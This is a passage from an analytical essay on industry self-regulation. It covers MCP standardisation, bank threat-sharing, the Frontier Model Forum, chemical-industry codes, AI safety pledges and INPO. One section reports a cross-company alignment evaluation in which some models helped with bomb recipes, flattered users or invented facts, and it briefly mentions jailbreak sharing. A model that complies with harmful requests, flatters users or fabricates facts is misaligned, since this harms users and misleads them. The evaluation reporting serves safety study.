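Suppose engineers are choosing between two ways to compress video, and the better one saves ten cents per device. Its inventor has a patent but can't charge more than about ten cents per device, or the engineers would choose the other method. Two years later, a hundred million devices use the better method, and switching would cost $5 each. The inventor can now demand almost $5 per device. Economists call this patent hold-up.

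The usual remedy is to ask members, before the body adopts the standard, to promise to license their patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. But companies can disagree widely about what is reasonable. Motorola had made such promises for patents used in Wi-Fi and video compression, and in 2010 it asked Microsoft for 2.25% of the price of the products that used them. Microsoft estimated that this would cost more than $4 billion a year. In 2013 an American judge set the reasonable amount at about $1.8 million a year, and a jury ordered Motorola to pay damages for breaking its promise.

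W3C adopted a stricter rule in 2004, after developers objected to a plan that would have allowed fees. Companies that help write a W3C standard must license the patents it needs free of charge. In both cases the promise works largely because a court will enforce it. Even compatibility standards, the easiest private agreements to sustain, rely on the law when one member could profit at the others' expense.

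### The Model Context Protocol

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a format for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, in November 2024. For example, the owner of a database runs a small program called an MCP server. When an AI application connects, the server lists the actions it offers, such as searching or adding records. The model picks an action, and the server carries it out and returns the result to the model. The same server works with every major AI application, according to AI Central's *Protocols in Production*.

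OpenAI adopted MCP, its rival's format, in March 2025, and Google said in April that it would do the same. Microsoft and Amazon adopted it too. By February 2026, monthly downloads of MCP's main software kits had reached 97 million, and there were more than 10,000 published servers. Monthly downloads had passed 110 million by May, according to The Sociable's *With 190 organizations now in the Agentic AI Foundation, Solvd joins*. Automated systems download the same software repeatedly, so download counts greatly exaggerate the number of users, but the number of servers alone would make it hard for any developer to leave.

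In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after many shared software projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard way to write instructions for coding agents, and Block contributed goose, a free program for building agents. Each founder therefore gave up something, and none had to accept a body built entirely around a competitor's work. In February 2026 the foundation appointed a governing board chair from Amazon's cloud business (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

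Membership of the Agentic AI Foundation grew from 146 organisations in February to 190 in May, 247 in August and 305 in October. The last two figures come from EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026). The members include the Chinese companies Huawei and Ant Group. A safety agreement between American and Chinese companies would be a remarkable achievement, given the rivalry between the two countries. A shared format needs much less trust, since a member that dislikes the others can still use it.

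Format wars have been mild so far. MCP doesn't cover how agents work with each other, and Google and IBM each produced a format for that in 2025. IBM's had merged into Google's, A2A, by August, two months after Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation. Neither company had disc factories or film contracts to protect, which probably made the merger easier.

Companies can still add private extensions to MCP. OpenAI built the apps inside ChatGPT on MCP but added its own way for them to display buttons and pictures. In November 2025, it and Anthropic proposed a common extension for the same purpose. A new version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, includes a general framework for extensions. This gives companies an approved way to experiment, but their products could become less compatible if popular features end up in extensions that only some of them support.

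The July version changed the core as well. Previously, an application and a server opened a session by exchanging messages, and the server had to store that session. The new version drops sessions, so any of several identical servers can answer any request, which suits large companies with a lot of traffic. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP 2026 Spec Changes* describes it as a break with the earlier standard. The change partly reopens the coordination problem, because the owners of thousands of servers have to decide when to switch, and each would prefer that the others switch first.

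By late 2026, MCP had the support of the main developers, a neutral owner and a procedure for changing it. Compliance is also unusually easy to check, because two products that implement the specification differently tend to fail when connected.

### How banks share warnings

Companies can also gain by exchanging warnings. American financial firms have done this since 1999 through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which they set up after a presidential directive asked important industries to organise against attacks on their computer systems. FS-ISAC now has several thousand members worldwide.

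A bank that finds an attack sends the centre details that others can use, such as the internet addresses the attackers used, the digital fingerprint of a malicious file or the wording of a fraudulent email. It can leave its name off. It also marks the warning with a colour that shows who may see it: red for only the people present, amber for organisations that need it, green for members and their partners, and clear for anyone. A member that ignores the colours can lose access.

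In September 2012, attackers began flooding the websites of large American banks with traffic, hitting different banks on different days. A bank attacked on Tuesday could tell the next one what to block on Wednesday. A bank gives up little advantage by helping a competitor this way, because customers seldom choose a bank for its ability to withstand such attacks. It also has a reason to help, since a theft at one bank may make people nervous about all of them.

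The formula from the previous section shows why reciprocity works so well here. Suppose six companies each discover one threat per period, that a warning costs its sender 1, and that it is worth 2 to each company that receives it. A company that shares earns 10 − 1 = 9. One that keeps quiet earns 10 until the others notice and cut it off, and then nothing. Sharing pays if

δ ≥ (10 − 9)/(10 − 0) = 0.1

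where δ is again what a dollar of profit next period is worth today. Even a very impatient company meets that. At δ = 0.9, the others could take 21 periods to notice a silent member, and sharing would still pay.

The result changes when sharing information does the sender more harm. If a warning would reveal an unreleased ability of the sender's next product, the sender might lose 9 instead of 1 by sharing it, and δ would have to reach 0.9 even if the others noticed immediately when a warning was withheld. Members would keep exchanging the warnings that do them little harm and withhold the rest. They would also have trouble proving that a member had withheld a warning, because they couldn't distinguish a company that was hiding a discovery from one that hadn't made any.

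Embarrassment also discourages companies from sharing threat information. A company that admits to a break-in may face lawsuits, regulators and worried customers. Anonymity helps a bank among thousands of others, but it would help much less in a group of six AI companies, where a description of the fault might be enough to identify the model.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is the closest equivalent to FS-ISAC among frontier developers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023, five days after making voluntary commitments at the White House. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Those six were still the only members in June 2026, when the Forum's executive director testified to Congress (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). The members did not include xAI, Europe's Mistral or any Chinese developer.

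The Forum is a non-profit trade association with a policy against lobbying. It publishes papers on good practice, pays for research and runs a private channel between its members. Its research funding began as the AI Safety Fund, which the founding companies and several philanthropists set up in October 2023 with just over $10 million. Meserole gives a similar figure for the total the Forum had allocated by June 2026. Anthropic alone took in that much about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the fund shows that the companies are willing to cooperate, but it is too small to test that willingness much.

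The private channel took longer. The founders had given the Forum a mandate to create one, but members' experts and lawyers spent about a year settling what companies could share and how to protect them legally. All the members signed an agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

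- Weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training.
- Threats, such as the identity or methods of people trying to break into or manipulate a model.
- Worrying capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or the ability to act without human direction.

Only members receive the information. A year later, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged all three kinds, including collections of jailbreaks. The Forum had also used the material to draft guidance on requests that could help either a legitimate researcher or an attacker, and it planned to try sharing information with frontier developers outside the group.

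The update doesn't give the number of warnings, the names of the companies that sent them or an example of harm they prevented. Felstead found very few public details of how the exchange works, and the text of the agreement isn't public. Some of this secrecy is sensible, since a published jailbreak would be useful to attackers. But the number of warnings would reveal almost nothing useful to them, and without it outsiders can't tell whether companies use the exchange often or hardly at all.

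Jailbreaks are probably the easiest information to share, because the same trick often works on several companies' models. Worrying capabilities are harder to share, because a company that warns rivals that its next model can find unknown software flaws also reveals how good the model is. Accidents inside a company, such as a test that goes out of control, don't have their own category. The Forum treats incident reporting as a separate activity in which information normally goes one way, from a company to an authority after the event. That makes sense for regulation, but rivals could learn most from a company's own mistakes, which the company also has the strongest reasons to hide.

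### Catching the copyists

Unauthorized distillation is a shared threat that directly costs the Forum's members money. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so that the new model gains many of the older one's abilities at a fraction of the price. Companies routinely distill their own models, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google object when competitors distill theirs without permission, and Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing so.

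In April 2026 unnamed sources said the three American companies were using the Forum to detect such copying, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, and the others declined to comment. Large-scale copying requires huge numbers of questions, which leave a pattern in a company's records. If one company recognises the pattern, the others can look for it too. One of the sources said US officials have estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit.

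Companies also have a safety argument for cooperating against distillation. Meserole told Congress that a copied model acquires the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that once somebody publishes such a model, anyone can misuse it. I find that argument reasonable, but the companies would want to stop distillation even without it. Their cooperation shows that rivals can unite against an outsider who takes their customers, but it is little evidence of whether they would report each other.

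Even here, the companies limited what they exchanged because they weren't sure what competition law allowed them to share. The exchange may also miss much of the copying. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, says that direct attempts to copy a model may be simple enough to stop, but a copyist can instead buy conversations that other people have had with the model, which are much harder to trace.

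The Forum has no power to inspect a laboratory, delay a release or compel a developer to join, and disclosure is voluntary even for members that signed its information-sharing agreement. It could presumably stop sending warnings to a member that never contributed, but that would leave a widely used model open to attacks the other members knew how to prevent, which would conflict with the Forum's safety purpose.

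### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In June and early July 2025 the two companies went further and ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Both published their results on 27 August. Relations weren't especially warm at the time, as Anthropic had recently restricted OpenAI's access to Claude over breaches of its terms of service, SQ Magazine noted.

Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through the ordinary API access that any software developer can buy, and each switched off some outer safety filters so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, all of which were already on sale.

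For much of its work, Anthropic had a version of Claude play users in invented situations. It held about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns with the models, plus 250 longer ones, and another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported that none of the models was "egregiously misaligned". But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped with plainly harmful requests, such as recipes for improvised bombs, sometimes when simply asked directly. Every model except o3 was at least somewhat too ready to flatter users, and o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's own models on most tests.

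OpenAI (2025) found that Claude was good at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but less resistant to jailbreaks than o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke invented facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and invented more facts.

Both companies warned against treating the results as a ranking. Each knew its own models better and had built its tests around them, and the test situations were deliberately extreme. Still, each published an unflattering finding about its own models as well as those about its rival's, and OpenAI said that Anthropic had tried scenarios that OpenAI had not. The two also exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings, which gave each a chance to object but also to soften what appeared.

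The exercise required very little commercial sacrifice. No launch depended on the results. GPT-5 came out in August, after the testing had finished, and OpenAI could say that the new model had already improved on several of the problems.

Neither company appears to have published a second round of tests. Earlier in 2026 they and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement for one, according to Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, which summarizes reporting by The Information. The agreement would again have covered only models already on sale, and each company would have promised not to keep the other's data. News reports from September differ on what happened next. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing. Two days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan,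 2026) reported that the deal had collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

The same two companies had completed one round without a binding contract, so Ehsan goes too far in blaming a trap that no voluntary safety agreement can escape. But a round that depends on goodwill each time is easy to postpone, and the difficulty seems to have started with the attempt to turn it into a lasting arrangement.

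### When keeping the rule costs money

A company that drops MCP loses customers, and one that stops sending warnings may stop receiving them. But a company that breaks a costly safety rule may face neither penalty and could gain customers.

Cooperation on easy matters might still make cooperation on hard ones easier. Safety staff at rival companies get to know each other, lawyers work out what they may discuss, and a company that has kept small promises is easier to believe when it makes a large one. The Forum's channel may have helped in this way. The mutual tests are the closest thing to a trial of this idea, and they aren't encouraging. They took few resources and both companies praised them, but a year later the two had still not managed to repeat them, even for models that any customer could buy.

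The companies seem to think that burdensome rules need a different kind of organisation. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic already belong to the Forum, yet they plan a separate body, SAFA, for safety standards. Stan reports that SAFA is modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers and can fine them or expel them from the business.

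## Safety codes without penalties: the chemical industry and the AI pledges

A code of conduct is the easiest kind of safety agreement to set up. Companies agree to follow a list of good practices and report on their own progress. Nobody inspects them, and a company that ignores the code faces no penalty. Most of the joint safety promises AI companies have made since 2023 work this way. The American chemical industry ran such a code for about fifteen years before outside checks became compulsory, and economists have measured what its members did during that time.

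Codes like this tend to appear in industries where companies share a reputation. If the public can't tell one company from another, an accident at one hurts them all, so each company wants the others to be careful. A code that persuades the public the industry has reformed helps every member, including those that have changed nothing.

### Why the worst performers want to join

A weakly enforced scheme tends to attract the firms that most need its good name and comply least with its rules. Economists call this adverse selection. For example, if restaurants can put a hygiene sign in the window without being inspected, a restaurant with mice in the kitchen has the most to gain from the sign and can display it without cleaning up.

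A company that pollutes heavily has more lawsuits and protests to fear than a clean one, so it benefits more from the safety code's good reputation. Following the code also costs it more, because the clean company already does most of what the code requires.

| | Clean company | Dirty company |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the code's good name | 3 | 8 |
| Cost of following the code | 1 | 10 |
| Gain from joining and following it | 2 | −2 |
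| Gain from joining and ignoring it | 3 | 8 |

If members had to follow the code, only the clean company would join. Without checks, the dirty company joins too and gains more than the clean one. The clean company also earns more by ignoring the code than by following it, so it may slacken after joining, which economists call moral hazard.

The public may eventually notice that members are no cleaner than other companies. If the good name then loses three-quarters of its value, a clean company that follows the code pays 1 for something worth 0.75, while the dirty company still gains 2 by ignoring the code.

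Inspection and expulsion can change this, but they need each other. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and expelling it publicly costs it L and denies it the good name, worth V. Joining in order to cheat pays as long as

(1 − q)V > qL

With V = 8 and L = 12, a company gains by joining and cheating until q, the chance of being caught, reaches 40%. If nobody inspects, q is zero and even a severe penalty deters no one. If an expelled company loses only the good name that membership gave it, L is zero, and a company that intends to cheat has nothing to lose by joining.

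### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Other chemical companies' shares also fell, according to *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003). Between 1980 and 1990 the proportion of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry dropped from 30% to 14%. Industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

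The industry's main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a code called Responsible Care in October 1989. The association had about 180 members, which made most of the industry's output, and each had to accept the code to remain a member. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes ten guiding principles and six more-detailed codes, with over 100 management practices between them. The six codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, customers' use of the products and relations with neighbours.

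The codes specified what companies had to organise but let them decide what results to aim for. For example, the pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but set no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices.

Each company assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the form. The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently violated the code, but by its own account it never expelled one. A member of its board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Oversight did tighten over time, as Nash describes in *Industry Codes of Practice*.

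| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Members must adopt the code, with no deadline. Only a hired consultant sees each company's progress. |
| 1994 | Members may ask for an outside review of their management systems. |
| 1996 | The board sets a deadline of the end of 1999 and lets one of its committees see the names of laggards. |
| 1998 | Each member must publish at least one goal and report on it. |
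| 2000 | The board decides to rank members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. |

About half the members had gone through the optional review by July 2000. The reviewers, who included chemical industry managers and at least one local resident, checked that a company had a plan for events such as a transport accident, but not whether the plan would work. The company decided who could see the reviewers' report. Some members reportedly resigned when the association pressed them to do more, so the pressure had some effect even without a formal penalty.

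### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox could test the code because American law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They collected the reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that figure.

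Adverse selection was present from the start. In 1990, firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to be members, as were firms in dirtier branches of the industry. Large, well-known companies that mainly made chemicals were also more likely to be members, but for a different reason. They had so much at stake in the industry's reputation that repairing it was worthwhile for them even if others did nothing. King and Lenox saw no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing in later, so the scheme didn't unravel as the simple theory suggests it might.

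Members then improved more slowly than non-members. On the scale King and Lenox used, members fell behind by 0.045 a year. Over six years, that adds up to about a third of the standard deviation between firms, which is 0.8. After 1990, the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 among members.

This doesn't prove that the code made members worse. Members may have reported their releases more honestly, or may already have made the easy cuts. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. That test was weak, though, because few firms had joined or left. None of their tests showed that members had improved faster.

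Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join. They studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Their method relies on companies joining with all their plants at once. If officials in New Jersey press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there, Responsible Care becomes more attractive to Dow, and if Dow joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too, although nothing has changed in Louisiana. This allows researchers to compare plants whose own pollution had little to do with the decision to join. For companies with a single plant, they used other clues, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before the code existed.

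Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase from joining offset between three and four years of that decline.

The size of that estimate is less certain than its precision implies. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, an earlier draft by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. In most versions of that analysis, membership made no difference on average, and in a few it raised toxic air pollution by 7–9%. The method also assumes that cleaner technology at one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants, which is debatable if engineers share knowledge across plants. But even the draft doesn't support the claim that the code made the average member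 cut pollution faster.

Perhaps joining Responsible Care made plants dirtier because regulators and campaigners left members alone and focused on non-members. King and Lenox suggest something similar to explain why non-members improved so much after 1990. If they are right, Responsible Care reduced pollution, but mostly at companies that did not join.

### Fewer accidents

The strongest evidence in the code's favour concerns accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and again corrected for companies' choice to join. It found that membership reduced accidents by about 69%, or roughly three accidents a year for every 100 plants.

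The same economists found that the programme both increased pollution and prevented accidents over the same period. The difference probably comes from who is harmed. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and appears on the evening news. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, and few of them notice. A company already wants fewer explosions, so it can use advice on preventing them and has little reason to cheat. A code without penalties seems to work best where it tells members how to do something that already benefits them.

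AI developers face a similar mixture of risks. A chatbot that insults customers loses its maker sales within days, but a model that makes it slightly easier to build a weapon may cost its maker nothing for years, and then other people suffer most of the harm. Unenforced pledges should therefore reduce the first kind of risk more than the second.

### Certification and expulsion

By 2002 the association had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry statement in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* explains that independent certification became mandatory for every participant in 2005.

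The two pollution studies end in 1996 and 2001, so neither can show whether certification fixed the problem. Certification should make it harder for a company to join and do nothing, since it must at least show an outsider its procedures. But an auditor who checks procedures can certify a plant that documents them well and still has high emissions. Certification would reduce pollution only if the procedures themselves did so, or if customers and regulators penalised companies that failed.

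In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King argues that successful programmes often have outsiders check compliance, backed by campaigners or the threat of regulation. He adds that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped improve Responsible Care. The order of events fits that account, since the industry accepted stricter checks after public data exposed the code's weakness.

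Lenox and Nash (2003) compared four trade association programmes to see whether expulsion keeps bad companies out, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. By Lenox's summary, dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, and cleaner firms tended to join another. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a record of expelling members that broke the rules, while the less successful ones had no such record.

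That is what the formula predicts, but four programmes are weak evidence, and they also differed in industry, customers and the strictness of their rules. Lenox calls the explanation speculative. Alternatively, a programme that attracts responsible companies may find it easier to expel the occasional bad one.

A voluntary association can expel members. American chemical distributors, which store and deliver chemicals for manufacturers, started their own code in 1991. Nash reports that their association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing an outside check of their policies, and later expelled nine more for refusing site inspections. But it wouldn't publish the companies' names, which spared them much of the embarrassment and kept L smaller than it could have been.

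### How AI companies scored

The White House commitments of July 2023 resemble Responsible Care in its early years. Seven companies signed first, eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises, which included testing their models, protecting them from theft and publishing their limitations. The commitments did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

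In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight promises. They gave credit only for what a company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies that signed in July 2023 scored higher as a group than those that signed later.

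The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies got zero. Some of the zeros may reflect silence rather than bad security, because a developer has strong commercial reasons to prevent theft and good reasons not to describe its defences in public. Outsiders can't tell the difference, which is a serious weakness in a public promise.

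The scores also don't measure how much the commitments changed companies' behavior. OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4's risks in March 2023, four months before it signed the White House commitments, so it would probably have earned some of its points anyway. King and Lenox could compare members with non-members because the law made both report their pollution. AI researchers have no such record for companies that didn't sign, and for those that did, they rely largely on what the companies choose to publish.

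Adverse selection may not have affected the AI commitments. The White House approached prominent developers, so a little-known company couldn't simply sign up to improve its image, and the first group to sign did better than the later ones. Moral hazard looks like the bigger problem, because companies got good publicity when they signed and no later reward depended on keeping the promises.

The 2024 Seoul commitments are easier to check in one respect, because they had a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris AI summit of February 2025. The framework states which dangers the company considers intolerable and what it will do as its models approach them. Four more companies later joined the original sixteen. By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks.

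Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded those twelve in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). Their 65 criteria, drawn from industries with long experience of dangerous technology, covered how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%.

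These scores rate the written frameworks, so a company's conduct could be better or worse than its score suggests. The criteria were also stricter than the Seoul text, so a score of 35% doesn't measure how much of its promise a company kept. Still, the AI companies could largely decide what their frameworks contained, much as chemical companies could choose their own pollution targets. Some also included clauses that let them relax their commitments if competitors didn't match them.

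### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest AI code, the ten principles that King Charles presented on 4 December 2026, is vaguer still. Under the principles, AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and its benefits and burdens should be shared fairly, according to LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King*. The code is named after Dumfries House in Scotland, where the King had gathered technology leaders in September. Microsoft and Amazon also sent executives to the launch at Buckingham Palace, The National reports.

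Responsible Care also began with ten principles, but it required its members to adopt six codes of practice and report on them every year. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) explains that the sponsors of the Dumfries House text only wanted to help people ask the right questions about AI. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the text for failing to regulate anyone.

It would be equally unwise to treat the principles as evidence that the companies have accepted limits. One principle says that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A developer and a hospital that used its model could both endorse that sentence and still go to court over who should pay for a wrong diagnosis. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at the launch that engineers would have to put the principles into practice,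 with clear accountability at each stage of a system's life. If the companies wrote down who is accountable at each stage, outsiders would have something to check.

### What codes can do without penalties

Codes can spread good practice even when they can't compel it. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of Responsible Care, and other industries had copied it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Nash describes interviews at sixteen medium-sized American member companies. Some said the code had changed little beyond their paperwork, while others called it a new way of thinking. But almost all had involved their employees more in relations with local communities, and all had begun to audit the safety of the firms that transported their chemicals.

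Safety frameworks spread among AI companies in much the same way. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI all published theirs in early February 2025, just before the deadline. Four companies are unlikely to have published voluntary frameworks so close together by chance, so the commitment almost certainly made some of them act sooner. Companies could also copy from the published frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that adopted the best existing practices among the twelve would score 52%, well above the highest actual score.

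A code can also give outsiders a standard for judging companies, but the case of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows the limits of this. In February 2025 xAI published a draft framework and promised a revised version within three months, a deadline it would not have had without the Seoul commitment. Critics publicly objected when xAI missed the deadline in May. The company still released a powerful new model, Grok 4, in July, and only published its finished framework in August. The missed deadline had no visible effect on the launch. It didn't keep the company out of later agreements either. SpaceX, which bought xAI in early 2026, signed the White House Accord that September.

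A voluntary safety standard becomes more useful when an outside body can penalize companies for breaking it. In 2025, California required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, or face a fine. Legislators could require this partly because several companies had already written such frameworks.

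## Inspection and expulsion by an industry body: nuclear power, stockbroking and the planned AI authority

An industry can also set up its own body, called a self-regulatory organisation, to inspect companies and punish those that break the rules. A government regulator often supervises it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar body in mind for SAFA. Two American examples have records long enough to judge: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects nuclear plants, and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers.

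### The working parts

A strict industry body needs an entry condition, which determines who may join and what a company loses by staying out. Its written rules must be precise enough for an inspector to find a breach. "Test models thoroughly" is too vague, but an inspector could check a rule that gave outsiders thirty days with each model before release. The body also needs inspectors, who can grade members instead of only passing or failing them. Finally, it needs a penalty, an appeal for members that think the inspectors were wrong, and funding that continues when a member objects to its decisions.

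Appeals may sound like a legal nicety, but they affect who joins. In the earlier example of a safety code, a clean company gained 3 from the code's good name and paid 1 to follow it. Suppose inspectors wrongly condemn a company that keeps the rules with probability f, and expulsion costs it 12 on top of the lost good name. The clean company will join only if

3(1 − f) − 12f − 1 ≥ 0

So f can't exceed about 13%. If the loss from expulsion were 40 instead of 12, f couldn't exceed about 5%. The harsher the penalty, the more accurate the inspectors have to be for careful companies to join, unless an appeal catches most of the inspectors' mistakes.

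### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from one of its two reactors. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

Nearly the same thing had happened eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed the open valve in time. Engineers at the company that built both reactors had written memos about the danger, but nobody gave the operators at Three Mile Island a clear warning.

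The accident released little radiation, but it hurt companies that had nothing to do with it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year. Owners of similar reactors had to shut them down for changes. A federal law passed before the accident also required the owners of all large reactors to share the cost if damage from an accident at any one of them exceeded its insurance. An owner's share can now exceed $150 million per reactor.

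A presidential commission recommended in October 1979 that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. The utilities had already started planning a body to do this, and INPO opened that December. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. The title of political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to the utilities' view that any one of them could ruin the rest.

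### Inspections and confidential grades

INPO's first leaders came from the US Navy's nuclear programme, which was famous for its strict discipline. They wrote standards that went beyond the NRC's legal minimum and covered both a plant's equipment and how people ran the plant.

An INPO team of roughly fifteen to twenty people visits each plant about every two years, usually for two weeks. Some members work for INPO and others are on loan from other utilities. They watch operators, follow maintenance crews, interview staff and review records. Then they discuss their findings with the plant's managers, who must respond with a plan to fix the problems. The inspectors on loan also take good ideas back to their own utilities.

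INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but Rees describes how its president showed them, plant by plant, to an annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive whose plant had done badly had to sit among his peers while they saw its grade. Many of the executives had never worked in a nuclear plant and might not have read a technical report on valve maintenance, but they could all understand the grades.

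Poor grades also cost money. The utilities own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which began in 1980 and covers losses such as the cost of replacement electricity after an accident. It requires its members to belong to INPO and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A utility that left INPO would therefore have to find other insurance for its nuclear plants, which would be difficult.

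### Peach Bottom

Rees's main example of INPO under strain is Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant owned by Philadelphia Electric. INPO's inspectors criticised the plant repeatedly in the 1980s, and the company's senior managers did too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC learned that operators had been sleeping on shift and ordered the plant to shut down.

Philadelphia Electric produced a recovery plan that put most of the blame on the operators. INPO thought management was to blame, and in January 1988 its president told the company so in a scathing letter. The letter became public, and the company's president and chairman both left within months. The plant earned nothing for two years, until the first of its reactors restarted in 1989.

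INPO had found the problem well before the shutdown but couldn't get the company to fix it. The NRC could close a plant, but its inspectors knew less than INPO did about how well the plant was managed. The two bodies were far more effective together, because a company that ignored INPO's private criticism risked having the NRC discover the same fault. INPO seems never to have expelled a member.

Confidentiality helped INPO's inspectors get honest answers, but it kept the public from checking their work. The campaign group Critical Mass sued for safety reports that INPO had shared with the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret. People living near a plant had to trust that a low grade would lead to action.

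### Did nuclear plants become safer?

The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than two a year by the early 1990s. Reactors produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and almost 90% by 2000.

INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience. Researchers could compare members with non-members in the chemical industry, but not in nuclear power, because every utility joined INPO at the start. Rees relied on interviews and documents, which can show how INPO changed managers' behaviour but not how large the effect was.

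INPO also missed years of corrosion at Davis-Besse, the same plant that had escaped an accident in 1977. In March 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only an inner lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC had missed the damage too. It had wanted the plant to shut for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the owner negotiated a delay until February 2002.

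### How much depended on the lack of competition

When the utilities founded INPO, they hardly competed. Each had a monopoly in its own area, and a state commission set its prices, usually high enough to cover reasonable costs. A utility that spent more on training could normally recover the money from its customers. Utilities also lost nothing by teaching each other how to run a plant well.

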